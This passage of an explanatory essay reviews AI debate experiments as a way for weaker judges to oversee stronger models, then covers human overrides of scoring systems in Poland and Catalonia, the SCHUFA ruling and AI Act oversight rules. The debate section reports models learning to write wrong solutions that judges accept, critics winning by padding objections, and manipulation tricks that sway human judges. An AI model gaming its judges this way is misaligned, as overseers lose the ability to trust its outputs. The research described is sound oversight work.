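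The participant first states how likely each answer seems, usually about 50 per cent. Each adviser then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. The statement can be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters quoted from the story. The software highlights these quotations in yellow, so the participant knows that the words appear in the story. One adviser might quote the captain's order to prepare the sickbay, and the other a line in which she burns a letter from the admiralty.

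The participant reads both statements and gives new probabilities, perhaps 70 per cent for the rescue. She can then stop, or ask who wrote the letter and continue for another round. In that round, the advisers can also dispute each other's claims.

Her score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability she finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue. Before the deduction for extra rounds, she scores −1 if she stops at 50 per cent, −0.15 if she gives the correct answer 90 per cent, and −3.32 if she gives the wrong answer 90 per cent. Confident mistakes lower her score so much that she does best on average by reporting what she believes. Each extra round lowers her score by 0.05, so she should continue only if she expects to learn something useful.

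Consultancy works the same way, but there is only one adviser, and he gets twice as much space. The researchers assign him the wrong answer half the time, and the participant does not know when.

### The first results

In the first attempts, reading arguments for each answer did not make people more accurate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people one argument per answer in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), then added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Participants could skim the story for 90 seconds, and Michael and colleagues suspected that participants had relied on what they skimmed and paid little attention to the arguments.

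Michael and colleagues therefore withheld the story completely and let participants continue for as long as they liked. They recruited 19 people, mostly members of New York University's debating team, who took turns as advisers and participants. The researchers also tried OpenAI's model GPT-4 as an adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then reported a larger test with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The test produced 953 judgements from 21 people on 47 questions.

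| Advisers | Correct without help | Correct with one adviser | Correct with two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues had no separate group without help, but nearly all their participants started close to 50 per cent. Khan and colleagues measured their figure of 60 per cent in a separate test of 24 questions.

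Both teams found that a second, opposing adviser raised accuracy by ten percentage points when the advisers were good at arguing. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that it fooled participants only 13 per cent of the time, while human consultants defending wrong answers fooled them 40 per cent of the time.

The result for human advisers is fairly weak evidence by itself. It comes from 154 debates and 96 consultancies, and the difference only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also began the consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people. The result is more convincing because it agrees with Khan and colleagues' larger experiment, although both teams used stories and questions from the same collection.

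### An adviser who is usually right

The researchers gave the consultant the wrong answer in half of the sessions, a higher error rate than any insurer would accept in a fraud-scoring system. This made trusting him especially risky, which makes debate look better by comparison.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the adviser chooses which answer to defend. They used AI models in every role, with weaker models in place of human judges, on nine tasks including reading, mathematics and logic. When the advisers had a text that the judge could not see, a consultant (an adviser arguing without an opponent) chose the correct answer 88 per cent of the time. The judges found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued against the adviser's choice, the judges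 were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

Overall accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose a scoring system makes the correct recommendation on 88 of 100 insurance claims. A clerk who approves every recommendation is right 88 times but catches no errors. A second clerk accepts 79 of the 88 correct recommendations and rejects six of the 12 wrong ones. She is right only 85 times, and nine of her 15 overrides are mistakes. An insurer that measured only accuracy would prefer the first clerk, whose review adds nothing. Whether the second clerk is worth having depends on how much harm the errors she catches would have done.

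Kenton and colleagues also found that debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but it had a clear advantage over letting the judging model answer alone only on tasks with a hidden text. On the other tasks, that advantage was small or absent. The judging models did best when they could read the hidden text themselves, so debate seems to have helped mainly by bringing them evidence they lacked. If the insurer can show the clerk the woman's records, it should do that before paying for two arguments about them.

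### Newer experiments with people

The advisers in those experiments were much weaker models than today's. Researchers have since tested people with stronger models and on questions closer to real disputes.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), asked people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Both groups were more accurate after a debate than after advice from a single consultant. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence rose by 20.0 per cent with a consultant and by 9.9 per cent with a debate.

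For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, and there was no hidden text. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. The share of correct answers rose from 41 to 58 per cent in the main debate group and went from 51 to 49 per cent with a single adviser.

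The percentages imply that these groups had only about 92 and 80 members. With so few people, a final score of 58 per cent could easily come from guessing, and so could the gap between the two final scores. Another group of about 127 people provides better evidence. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 63 per cent after they read a debate, and discussing it with each other afterwards did not improve it further (62 per cent).

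Carro and colleagues recommend voting without discussion. Individual participants in their study were right about 61 per cent of the time after reading a debate. Combining their answers into group votes raised this only slightly, to 62.5 per cent, or to 65 per cent if more confident members counted for more. Pooling helped more in the study by Khan and colleagues, where combining several people's answers to each question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates from 88 per cent to between 95 and 98 per cent. By comparison, five people who are each right 88 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently would reach almost 99 per cent by majority vote.

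*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most discouraging results. In the study, 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story they had not read. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side pad its argument with extra words, use professional-sounding jargon, reason fallaciously, or repeatedly return to facts from the opening. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right.

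Only about 52 per cent of the participants who read a manipulated debate picked the culprit. The researchers had made the task hard, so this result doesn't mean that debate is generally no better than guessing. They chose the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had most often believed guilty. They also kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI models and had not backfired with any of the others.

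People were poor at spotting manipulation. They reported biased arguing in 55 per cent of the manipulated debates, but also in 49 per cent of the ordinary ones. The 30 per cent who correctly named the manipulating side were less likely to vote for it, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Some of them presumably rejected a correct accusation because they disliked how the adviser argued for it. A reviewer warned about persuasive language might make the same mistake.

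Liu and colleagues also report that participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the correct side spoke first, and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The order was fixed for each story, with the correct side speaking first in two of the four, and those two may have been easier. If the order did cause the difference, the result would contradict the earlier experiments on mock jurors, who gave more weight to what came last.

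Results with people are therefore mixed at the end of 2026. An opponent helps when one side has to quote from a text the participant can't see. The evidence is thinner when the participant lacks expertise rather than access to the text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, describes mostly negative findings from an experiment in which people who could not program judged debates about computer code. Those findings are directly relevant to the clerk who has all the documents but does not know what a fraud score means.

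### An opponent, quotations and questions

The participants' mistakes show why an opponent helps. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong judgements in their main test. In 74 per cent of the mistaken consultancies, the participant had failed to get the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. The adviser could quote lines that seemed to support that answer and leave out the ones that refuted it. An opponent who has read the same story can quote the missing lines.

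This also makes the result depend on the opponent's skill. In 67 per cent of the debates that ended in the wrong answer, the adviser arguing for the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. A defendant in a Taiwanese citizen judge trial faces a similar risk if their lawyer is careless.

In a German courtroom, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer have both read the file, so a lay judge hears something like a debate. When she withdraws to deliberate, the professional judge is the only person in the room who has read it. He is trying to reach the right answer, unlike a consultant told by researchers to defend a wrong one. But if he has overlooked a page, the defence lawyer isn't there to point it out. The deliberation is closest to Kenton and colleagues' version of consultancy, in which a usually reliable adviser was almost as convincing when wrong as when right.

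An opponent helps only if the person deciding examines the opponent's objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second criticise it, and a third, weaker model decide whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judging model at recognising errors, and the judging model checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the judging model mostly summarised the objections as if they were testimony and did much less checking. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference. If people behave similarly, an insurer could get most of the benefit from one independent objection to each refusal, provided the clerk has time to look into it.

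Checked quotations seem to matter at least as much as the arguments around them. In a test by Khan and colleagues, AI judges were least accurate when advisers could only argue and most accurate when advisers could only quote. Of the 16 human participants who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on the quotations. In Liu and colleagues' study, people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. Those who cited physical evidence may just have been more careful readers, or had a story in which that evidence was clearer.

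Khan and colleagues found that participants were equally accurate whether they could question the advisers after each round of a debate or only read the debate afterwards. Michael and colleagues did see some participants draw out the decisive passage by careful questioning, but a person who doesn't know what a text contains, like the lay judge who has never heard of the red jacket, often cannot tell what to ask about. A right to question the system's operator would be a poor substitute for someone who has seen the records and wants to find the mistake.

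### When the wrong adviser is persuasive

Researchers hope that debate will become more reliable as models get better at arguing, because the truth should be easier to defend than a falsehood. Khan and colleagues found some support for this with AI judges, who chose the correct answer more often when both debaters were made more persuasive, but less often when a single consultant was. A company that makes its system's explanations more persuasive to clerks may therefore be making the clerks worse at catching errors.

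In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges became more accurate as the debaters improved. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging whether each solution was correct. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this. In early trials, however, the judge favoured long objections, and the critics learned to win almost every time by writing more. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, which sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a real error.

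Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people have weaknesses of this kind too. The debaters in that study had not been trained on human verdicts, and a system trained on thousands of clerks' decisions might find more effective tricks. A reviewer who did well against GPT-4-Turbo in 2024 might still be misled by such a system.

### What a checked quotation leaves open

The researchers could count correct answers because they had picked questions on which careful readers of the story agreed. Even so, Michael and colleagues' advisers judged roughly one question in ten completely ambiguous. A court deciding whether a neighbour is believable has no answer key, and neither does an insurer refusing a claim. We can learn even less from these experiments about how severe a sentence should be.

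The story was also true by definition, so the participant could rely on any quotation that appeared in it. But a quotation tool would also highlight the previous tenant's claim under the insured woman's name, because those words are in the database. Only the woman herself, or somebody with access to another source, could point out that the entry is wrong.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical analysis of a person questioning a single AI adviser, distinguishes two ways a check can fail. The check may let a false claim through even when the person does it properly, or the person may do it wrongly. If the first happened with 20 per cent of false claims and the second with 10 per cent (both figures are invented), at most 30 per cent of false claims would pass one check, and under 3 per cent would pass three independent checks. But three checks against the same faulty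 database are not independent, and the false claim under the woman's name would pass all three.

An adviser's argument also need not reveal how the adviser reached its answer. In most of these experiments it could not, because the researchers had told the adviser which answer to defend. Khan and colleagues' models planned their arguments in notes that the participants never saw. Participants could still choose correctly by comparing the argument with the quoted passages, because they did not need to know why the model had argued for an answer to judge whether it was right.

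A clerk often needs to know both whether the facts in an explanation are correct and whether they caused the score. Suppose the insurer's system attributes the score of 81 to the earlier false claim at the woman's address. The clerk can telephone her, learn that the claim was the previous tenant's, and correct the entry. He still can't be sure that the entry caused the score, which might come mainly from the system's crude rule about new policies. He can find out more by running the corrected claim through the system again. If the score stays at 81, the explanation was at best incomplete, and other customers with new policies may be getting the same treatment.

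## Officials who may overrule a computer's score: Poland, Catalonia and the SCHUFA ruling

Public authorities rarely know how often their officials decide correctly, but they can count how often officials override a computer's recommendation. The known rates are very low. Job-centre clerks in Poland and prison staff in Catalonia could change a computer's classification but almost never did.

### Poland: clerks who met the person but never saw the formula

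Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which decided what help they could apply for. People in profile I, whom the system rated as easy to employ, mostly got help finding vacancies. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes, including training and subsidised work. People in profile III no longer had to look for work, but they lost access to nearly all the regular programmes. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that 2 per cent of the unemployed were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

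The system used 24 pieces of information. Eight of them, such as age and length of unemployment, came from the person's registration. The clerk entered the rest during an interview by choosing from fixed lists of answers. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. It then weighted the points, added them up and recommended a profile.

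The clerk made the final choice but did not see how the software had calculated its recommendation. The ministry kept the formula secret because it feared that people would manipulate their answers. The sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors had instructions to hide the questionnaire from the people they interviewed, and that nobody could appeal against a profile.

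This clerk was much better placed to review a score than the insurance clerk who sees only a score of 81. She had met the person and entered most of the data herself, so she resembled a lay judge who has heard the witnesses, and the only thing she didn't know was how the system worked.

The clerk could accept the recommendation without giving a reason, but had to justify any change. HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. Clerks changed 0.58 per cent of profiles, according to the figure usually quoted. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* puts the share at under 1 per cent, though it wrongly describes the system as AI, when it only added up points under fixed rules. Sociologists who studied the system later put the share at under 4 per cent. The figures are compatible and may cover different periods, so "under 4 per cent"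 is the safer one to use.

In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 per cent of job-centre staff said the system was useless in their everyday work. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that clerks were reluctant to overrule the system even though they were critical of it. Some worked around it instead of openly overruling it. For example, a clerk who thought a man belonged in profile II could choose interview answers that led the software to recommend that profile. The records would then show the clerk agreeing with the computer, although she had decided the case herself. The override rate therefore understates how often clerks influenced the result, by an unknown amount.

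### A change in the formula that clerks should have noticed

Despite the low rate, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the Polish system failed basic methodological standards. The data on unemployed people were unreliable, and the ministry had fitted the formula to assumptions made in advance instead of to the results of its analyses. The ministry wanted about 60 per cent of people in profile II and 20 per cent in each of the other two, and it adjusted the formula on pilot data until the shares roughly matched those targets.

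Some of the questions were odd too. One asked what people could do to improve their chances of finding work, and the possible answers included working without a contract, which Polish labour law forbids. According to a ministry handbook for clerks, every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" indicated a desirable attitude.

In 2015 the ministry changed its targets to 15, 70 and 15 per cent and adjusted the formula again. It expected these changes to alter the profiles of more than 10 per cent of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. The changes allow a rough test of how independently the clerks were judging.

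Out of 1,000 unemployed people, at least 100 would get a different profile under the new formula than under the old one. A clerk with a firm view of the right profile for each of these 100 people would have to disagree with at least one of the two formulas every time. If clerks had always acted on such views, they would have made at least 100 corrections under the two formulas together, an average of 5 per cent under each. The actual rate was under 4 per cent. If it was 0.58 per cent under both formulas, clerks would have made only about 12 corrections.

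The test relies on the ministry's forecast and on the override rate staying low under both formulas. It also can't distinguish clerks who deferred from those who had no firm view or who changed the answers to get the profile they wanted. But it rules out the most flattering explanation, that clerks rarely overruled the system because it nearly always gave the profile they would have chosen.

The system ended because of a legal defect, not because clerks were reluctant to overrule it. After a campaign by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, the human rights commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal. In 2018 the Tribunal found it unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, specified which personal data the job centres could use. The government stopped using the system in 2019.

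### Catalonia: a traffic light for prisoners

RisCanvi estimates how dangerous a prisoner is likely to be. The Catalan authorities had it developed in 2009 because prison officials were worried about violent reoffending after release. Karimi-Haghighi and Castillo (2021) describe six-monthly evaluations that predict violent reoffending, self-harm, violence inside the prison and breaches of prison leave. Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), an audit held by the Catalan justice department, lists general reoffending as another predicted outcome.

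Staff interview the prisoner and enter information on 43 risk factors, including education, history of violence and mental health. According to Euronews (2024), more than 100 validators review the data, and the system rates the prisoner red, yellow or green for high, medium or low risk. An audit that Euronews describes found that the exact calculations were "opaque" and that frontline staff were confused about how the system determined the risk. Like the Polish clerks, these officials know a lot about the person but little about how the system reaches its result.

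AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that 750 people use the system daily. The professionals who decide on parole do not have to agree with its score, but their assessment matches it in the great majority of cases. The usually quoted rate of disagreement, about 3 per cent, is less well documented than the Polish rate and is best treated as a rough estimate.

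The main risk for an official who departs from a score is probably blame. If the official recommends parole for a prisoner rated red and the prisoner then attacks someone, the official is on record as having ignored a warning. If the official follows the rating and the prisoner stays inside, nobody finds out whether he would have behaved well after release. An official who wants to avoid trouble therefore has a reason to follow high scores, even when he doubts them.

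The system was still in use in early 2025. Dribia Data Research had proposed changes to the algorithm and its transparency, and Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reported that the Catalan government planned to update it that year.

### What a low override rate can mean

These rates are as hard to interpret as the 1.4 per cent of verdicts that lay judges change, because officials who let a score stand may agree with it, defer to it, or have had no time to check it properly.

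Suppose three offices each review 1,000 computer scores and override 30.

| | Wrong scores before review | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores wrongly changed | Wrong results after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 200 | 20 | 10 | 190 |
| Office C | 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

All three offices have an override rate of 3 per cent, but Office A's reviewers are perfect, Office B's miss 90 per cent of the errors, and Office C would do better without reviewers. A supervisor who sees only the override rate cannot tell the offices apart, and rewarding a higher rate may turn a good office into a bad one.

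Some evidence suggests that lack of time matters. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska include working conditions among the factors that shaped how clerks used the Polish system, though HIIG and GISWatch give no average length for the interviews. *How Context Matters*, another study of the system, also argues that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology affect what staff can oversee, and that earlier research concentrated on people's cognitive limitations. If so, a course on resisting computer advice would not much help a clerk who has to justify every change to a manager and has people waiting to see her.

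Ara reports that 7,302 prisoners in Catalonia were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, because staff had not yet assessed them or had last done so more than six months earlier. These figures don't show that an assessment would have prevented the violence. But if staff often can't reassess prisoners every six months, they probably don't have much time to reconsider each score either.

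### Testing reviewers with errors that are already known

To find out how good its reviewers are, an authority has to give them some cases with scores it knows are wrong. For example, an insurer could take 200 old claims, attach a stranger's fraud record to each, let the system recalculate the scores, and mix the claims with the clerks' ordinary work. It would then count how many of the 200 wrong scores the clerks caught and how often they overrode correct ones, because a clerk who overrides every score catches every error. It would also have to intercept the planted cases before a refusal went out to a real customer.

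Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the share that clerks catch. If they catch 2 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 32 per cent. If they catch 20 out of 200, it is probably between 6 and 15 per cent.

The same test can help separate deference from lack of time. If clerks with twenty minutes for each claim catch many more errors than those with four, time is part of the problem. If a clerk writes down the right answer before seeing the score and then switches to the wrong one, he is deferring. If he gets the answer wrong before seeing the score, he may lack information or training.

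Real outcomes are a less reliable guide to errors. The Eticas Foundation cites a Catalan study of 410 prisoners who received temporary release in 2010. Of those rated as having a high or medium risk of violence, 42.7 per cent did not reoffend, but this is not an error rate. If a medium rating means that three in ten such prisoners will reoffend, the other seven would be expected not to, and no official could have known in advance which seven. The authorities also don't learn how the prisoners they kept inside, who often have the highest scores, would have behaved if released.

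Experiments can come closer to measuring the value of human review than an override rate does. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi to test whether such a tool improves people's predictions of who will commit a new crime and return to prison after release, and whether professionals predict better than non-experts. But participants in an experiment do not have to answer for a release that goes wrong, so they may overrule a score more freely than prison staff would.

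Planted errors are also limited, because they show whether a clerk notices a false record but not whether she would notice a bad formula. A Polish clerk who interviewed people one at a time could not see that the ministry had fixed the size of each profile in advance. To discover this, someone would have had to compare thousands of cases, and the ministry withheld the information an outsider needed to do so.

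### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

European data protection law also has to deal with officials who nearly always follow a score. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

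*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which a company can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. Having a clerk approve every score isn't enough, because oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". According to the consultation, however, nobody has yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

The best-known ruling on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) that is usually named after SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some of it as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its methods in broad terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information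 and that its customers made the decisions.

SCHUFA said that it had not decided anything and so did not owe OQ the explanation that the Regulation requires for automated decisions. The lender had made the decision, but lenders generally don't know how the agency calculates its scores. Each could therefore send her to the other without having to explain the refusal.

The Court closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision, reading that word broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA calculated scores automatically, and according to the German court that had referred the case, banks refused a consumer's loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court therefore held that calculating a score is automated decision-making if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. The agency may then calculate the score only under one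 of the exceptions. The German judges seriously doubted that German law on scoring provided a valid exception, and the Court left that question to them.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the outcome depends on a finding of fact about how banks behave. A bank that used the same score as one consideration among many might not be drawing strongly on it. A written rule that a human has the final say does not settle the question, which depends on how people use the score in practice.

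An overall override rate is also a poor measure of how strongly an organisation relies on a score. Suppose 50 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have low scores, and the bank lends to 25 of them but follows the score for everyone else. Its override rate is 2.5 per cent, yet half the people with low scores get a loan. A sensible application of the Court's test would measure how often a bad score leads to a bad result. In Poland, if every correction had helped someone in profile III, an overall rate of 4 per cent would mean that about 12 per cent of the people in that profile were moved to a better one. At an overall rate of 0.58 per cent, that share would be less than 2 per cent.

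If a score is very accurate, a bank employee who examines each case carefully will still agree with it nearly every time. The Court's reasoning can count against her, because her record will look like that of a colleague who never reads anything. An employer who wants to stay outside Article 22 might then press employees to disagree more often, which would be a mistake because applicants gain nothing from arbitrary overrides. A bank would have a better case if it could show what the employee looked at and how many planted errors she caught, although the Court did not discuss such evidence.

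### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

Fourteen months later, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what people can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

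An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. A second court asked an expert what the agency should have to disclose. He wanted CK to receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. He also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the answer.

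The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form that she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The explanation must cover which of her personal data the agency used and how. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result.

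For the woman whose flat was burgled, such an explanation might be that her fraud score would have been 30 instead of 81 without the earlier false claim recorded at her address. She would know at once that the claim was the previous tenant's, which would have taken her much longer to work out from the formula. Another explanation might be that her score would have been 40 if she had held her policy for a year. She could not correct that fact, but she could argue that it is a poor reason to call her a fraud.

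An explanation like this can still be incomplete. The insurer may mention only the factor that makes the system look more reasonable. She also has to trust that the figure of 30 is correct. In CK's case, the explanation contradicted the real result, and the Court held that the agency had to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied people access where it would reveal a business secret. The Court rejected this blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the affected person may see.

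### Where this leaves the reviewer

Neither judgment gives the reviewer a right to see anything. The right to an explanation belongs to the affected person, and only the authority or court is certain to see the disputed trade secrets. A clerk could therefore know less about a score than the customer whose claim he is refusing. Something like this happened in the Netherlands, where the authorities introduced a system in 2013 to detect fraudulent applications for child benefits. According to *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, they immediately suspended payments to applicants the system flagged as risky, and officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Nobody told these officials why an application had scored so highly. The system approved low-risk applications automatically, so the officials had no ordinary cases to compare with the suspicious ones.

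Human intervention under Article 22 achieves little if it comes from a reviewer like this. If the woman contests the refusal and her claim returns to the same clerk with the same screen, he has only her word to weigh against a score of 81. He needs at least the records behind the score and the power to correct them. The AI Act has separate rules on human oversight for high-risk systems, but the insurer does not have to wait for a legal duty. If it must prepare an explanation for the woman anyway, it can show the clerk the same explanation before he decides.

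He could then do a useful check without knowing the formula. CK's agency sent her information suggesting good credit, but her actual assessment led to a refusal. She could not see the assessment, and the phone company presumably never saw what the agency had told her. A clerk with the score, the records and the explanation could spot such a contradiction and hold back the refusal until somebody had resolved it.

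## The European two-person check on face recognition

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule much like the German voting requirement. When software identifies a person from a distance, usually by their face, the company or authority using it may not act on the result until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both people can look at the photographs, whereas the insurance clerk has only a score of 81. If two people who can see the evidence still confirm the software's mistakes, giving the clerk the records and a colleague may not be enough either.

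### What Article 14 requires

The rule is part of Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems. This legal category includes systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. They must be able to disregard or reverse a result, decide not to use the system, or stop it.

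The article does not expressly give overseers access to the records about the affected person. A clerk could receive a good manual and a course on automation bias without seeing the previous tenant's claim. His employer's system is probably not high-risk, because the Act lists insurance systems as high-risk only when they are used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies.

People can also know about automation bias and still be swayed by it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a clerk took the course, but to find out whether he catches wrong results, testers have to plant some.

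Paragraph 5 adds the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which software compares a person's face or another physical feature with a database, typically without that person taking part. The rule does not cover a passport gate that only checks whether a traveller is who she claims to be. The Act's recitals, which explain the reasons for its articles, justify the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. According to the recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one of them may be the system's operator. An organisation may therefore need only one extra reviewer.

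Under the Act, the two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A parliament can therefore exempt a police force, which cannot exempt itself. In these fields a false match can lead to someone being detained or refused entry to a country, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most. The requirement would still apply to, for example, a stadium operator that uses cameras to compare visitors with a list of banned fans, if data protection law allows such cameras.

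### When the duties begin

Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it with an amending law that the Commission had proposed in 2025. According to the National Law Review, this law entered into force on 27 July 2026. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies that are to assess compliance. The legislators left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

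Many systems will have more time to comply, or will be exempt. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, the rules cover a high-risk system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A private company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and never have to provide the second reviewer, unless the system's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. AI components of the EU's large shared databases have until the end of 2030 if they were in service before August 2027.

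### One objection is enough

In a German local court, two of the three judges have to object to prevent a conviction, while under the European rule either reviewer can prevent action alone. Both rules protect the person the decision is about, because without enough votes to act, the defendant goes free and the stadium lets the visitor in.

Failing to act on a match can also do harm. Suppose a search of station cameras seems to find a kidnapped child, and one of the two reviewers is unsure. The rule makes no exception for identifications that would help the person identified, so unless national law has lifted the requirement, nobody may act on the match, and the police would have to rely on other evidence. The rule also requires no human check when the software wrongly finds no match.

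Unlike a reviewer who has only a score, these two people can compare the faces themselves. They do not need to know how the software works to see that the two faces have differently shaped ears. But people are surprisingly bad at comparing strangers' faces, even though they recognise their friends easily.

### How well people check the software's suggestions

The Australian passport office uses face recognition to catch people who apply for a second passport under another name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those of existing passport holders and shows staff the most similar faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) recreated this task with real passport photographs and a database of more than a million images. Each participant saw 180 applicants, each with a list of eight faces, and had 18 seconds per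 list to pick out the applicant or say the applicant was not there. Half of the lists contained an older photograph of the applicant, and the rest contained only lookalikes.

| Who checked the lists | People | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

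Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50 per cent, slightly more than the passport staff, and would have caught no fraud. Long-serving staff did no better than newcomers. The specialists did much better, though there were only seven of them. They chose the wrong face less often than the others but overlooked the right one just as often.

White and colleagues attribute participants' errors partly to the software's skill at finding lookalikes. The person who looks most like you in a village of 500 may not look much like you, but a million passport holders probably include several who do, and the software finds them. This could also explain why participants did slightly better with non-white applicants, even though people usually find it harder to tell apart faces from an ethnic group other than their own. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white,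 so the software had fewer lookalikes to find for non-white applicants.

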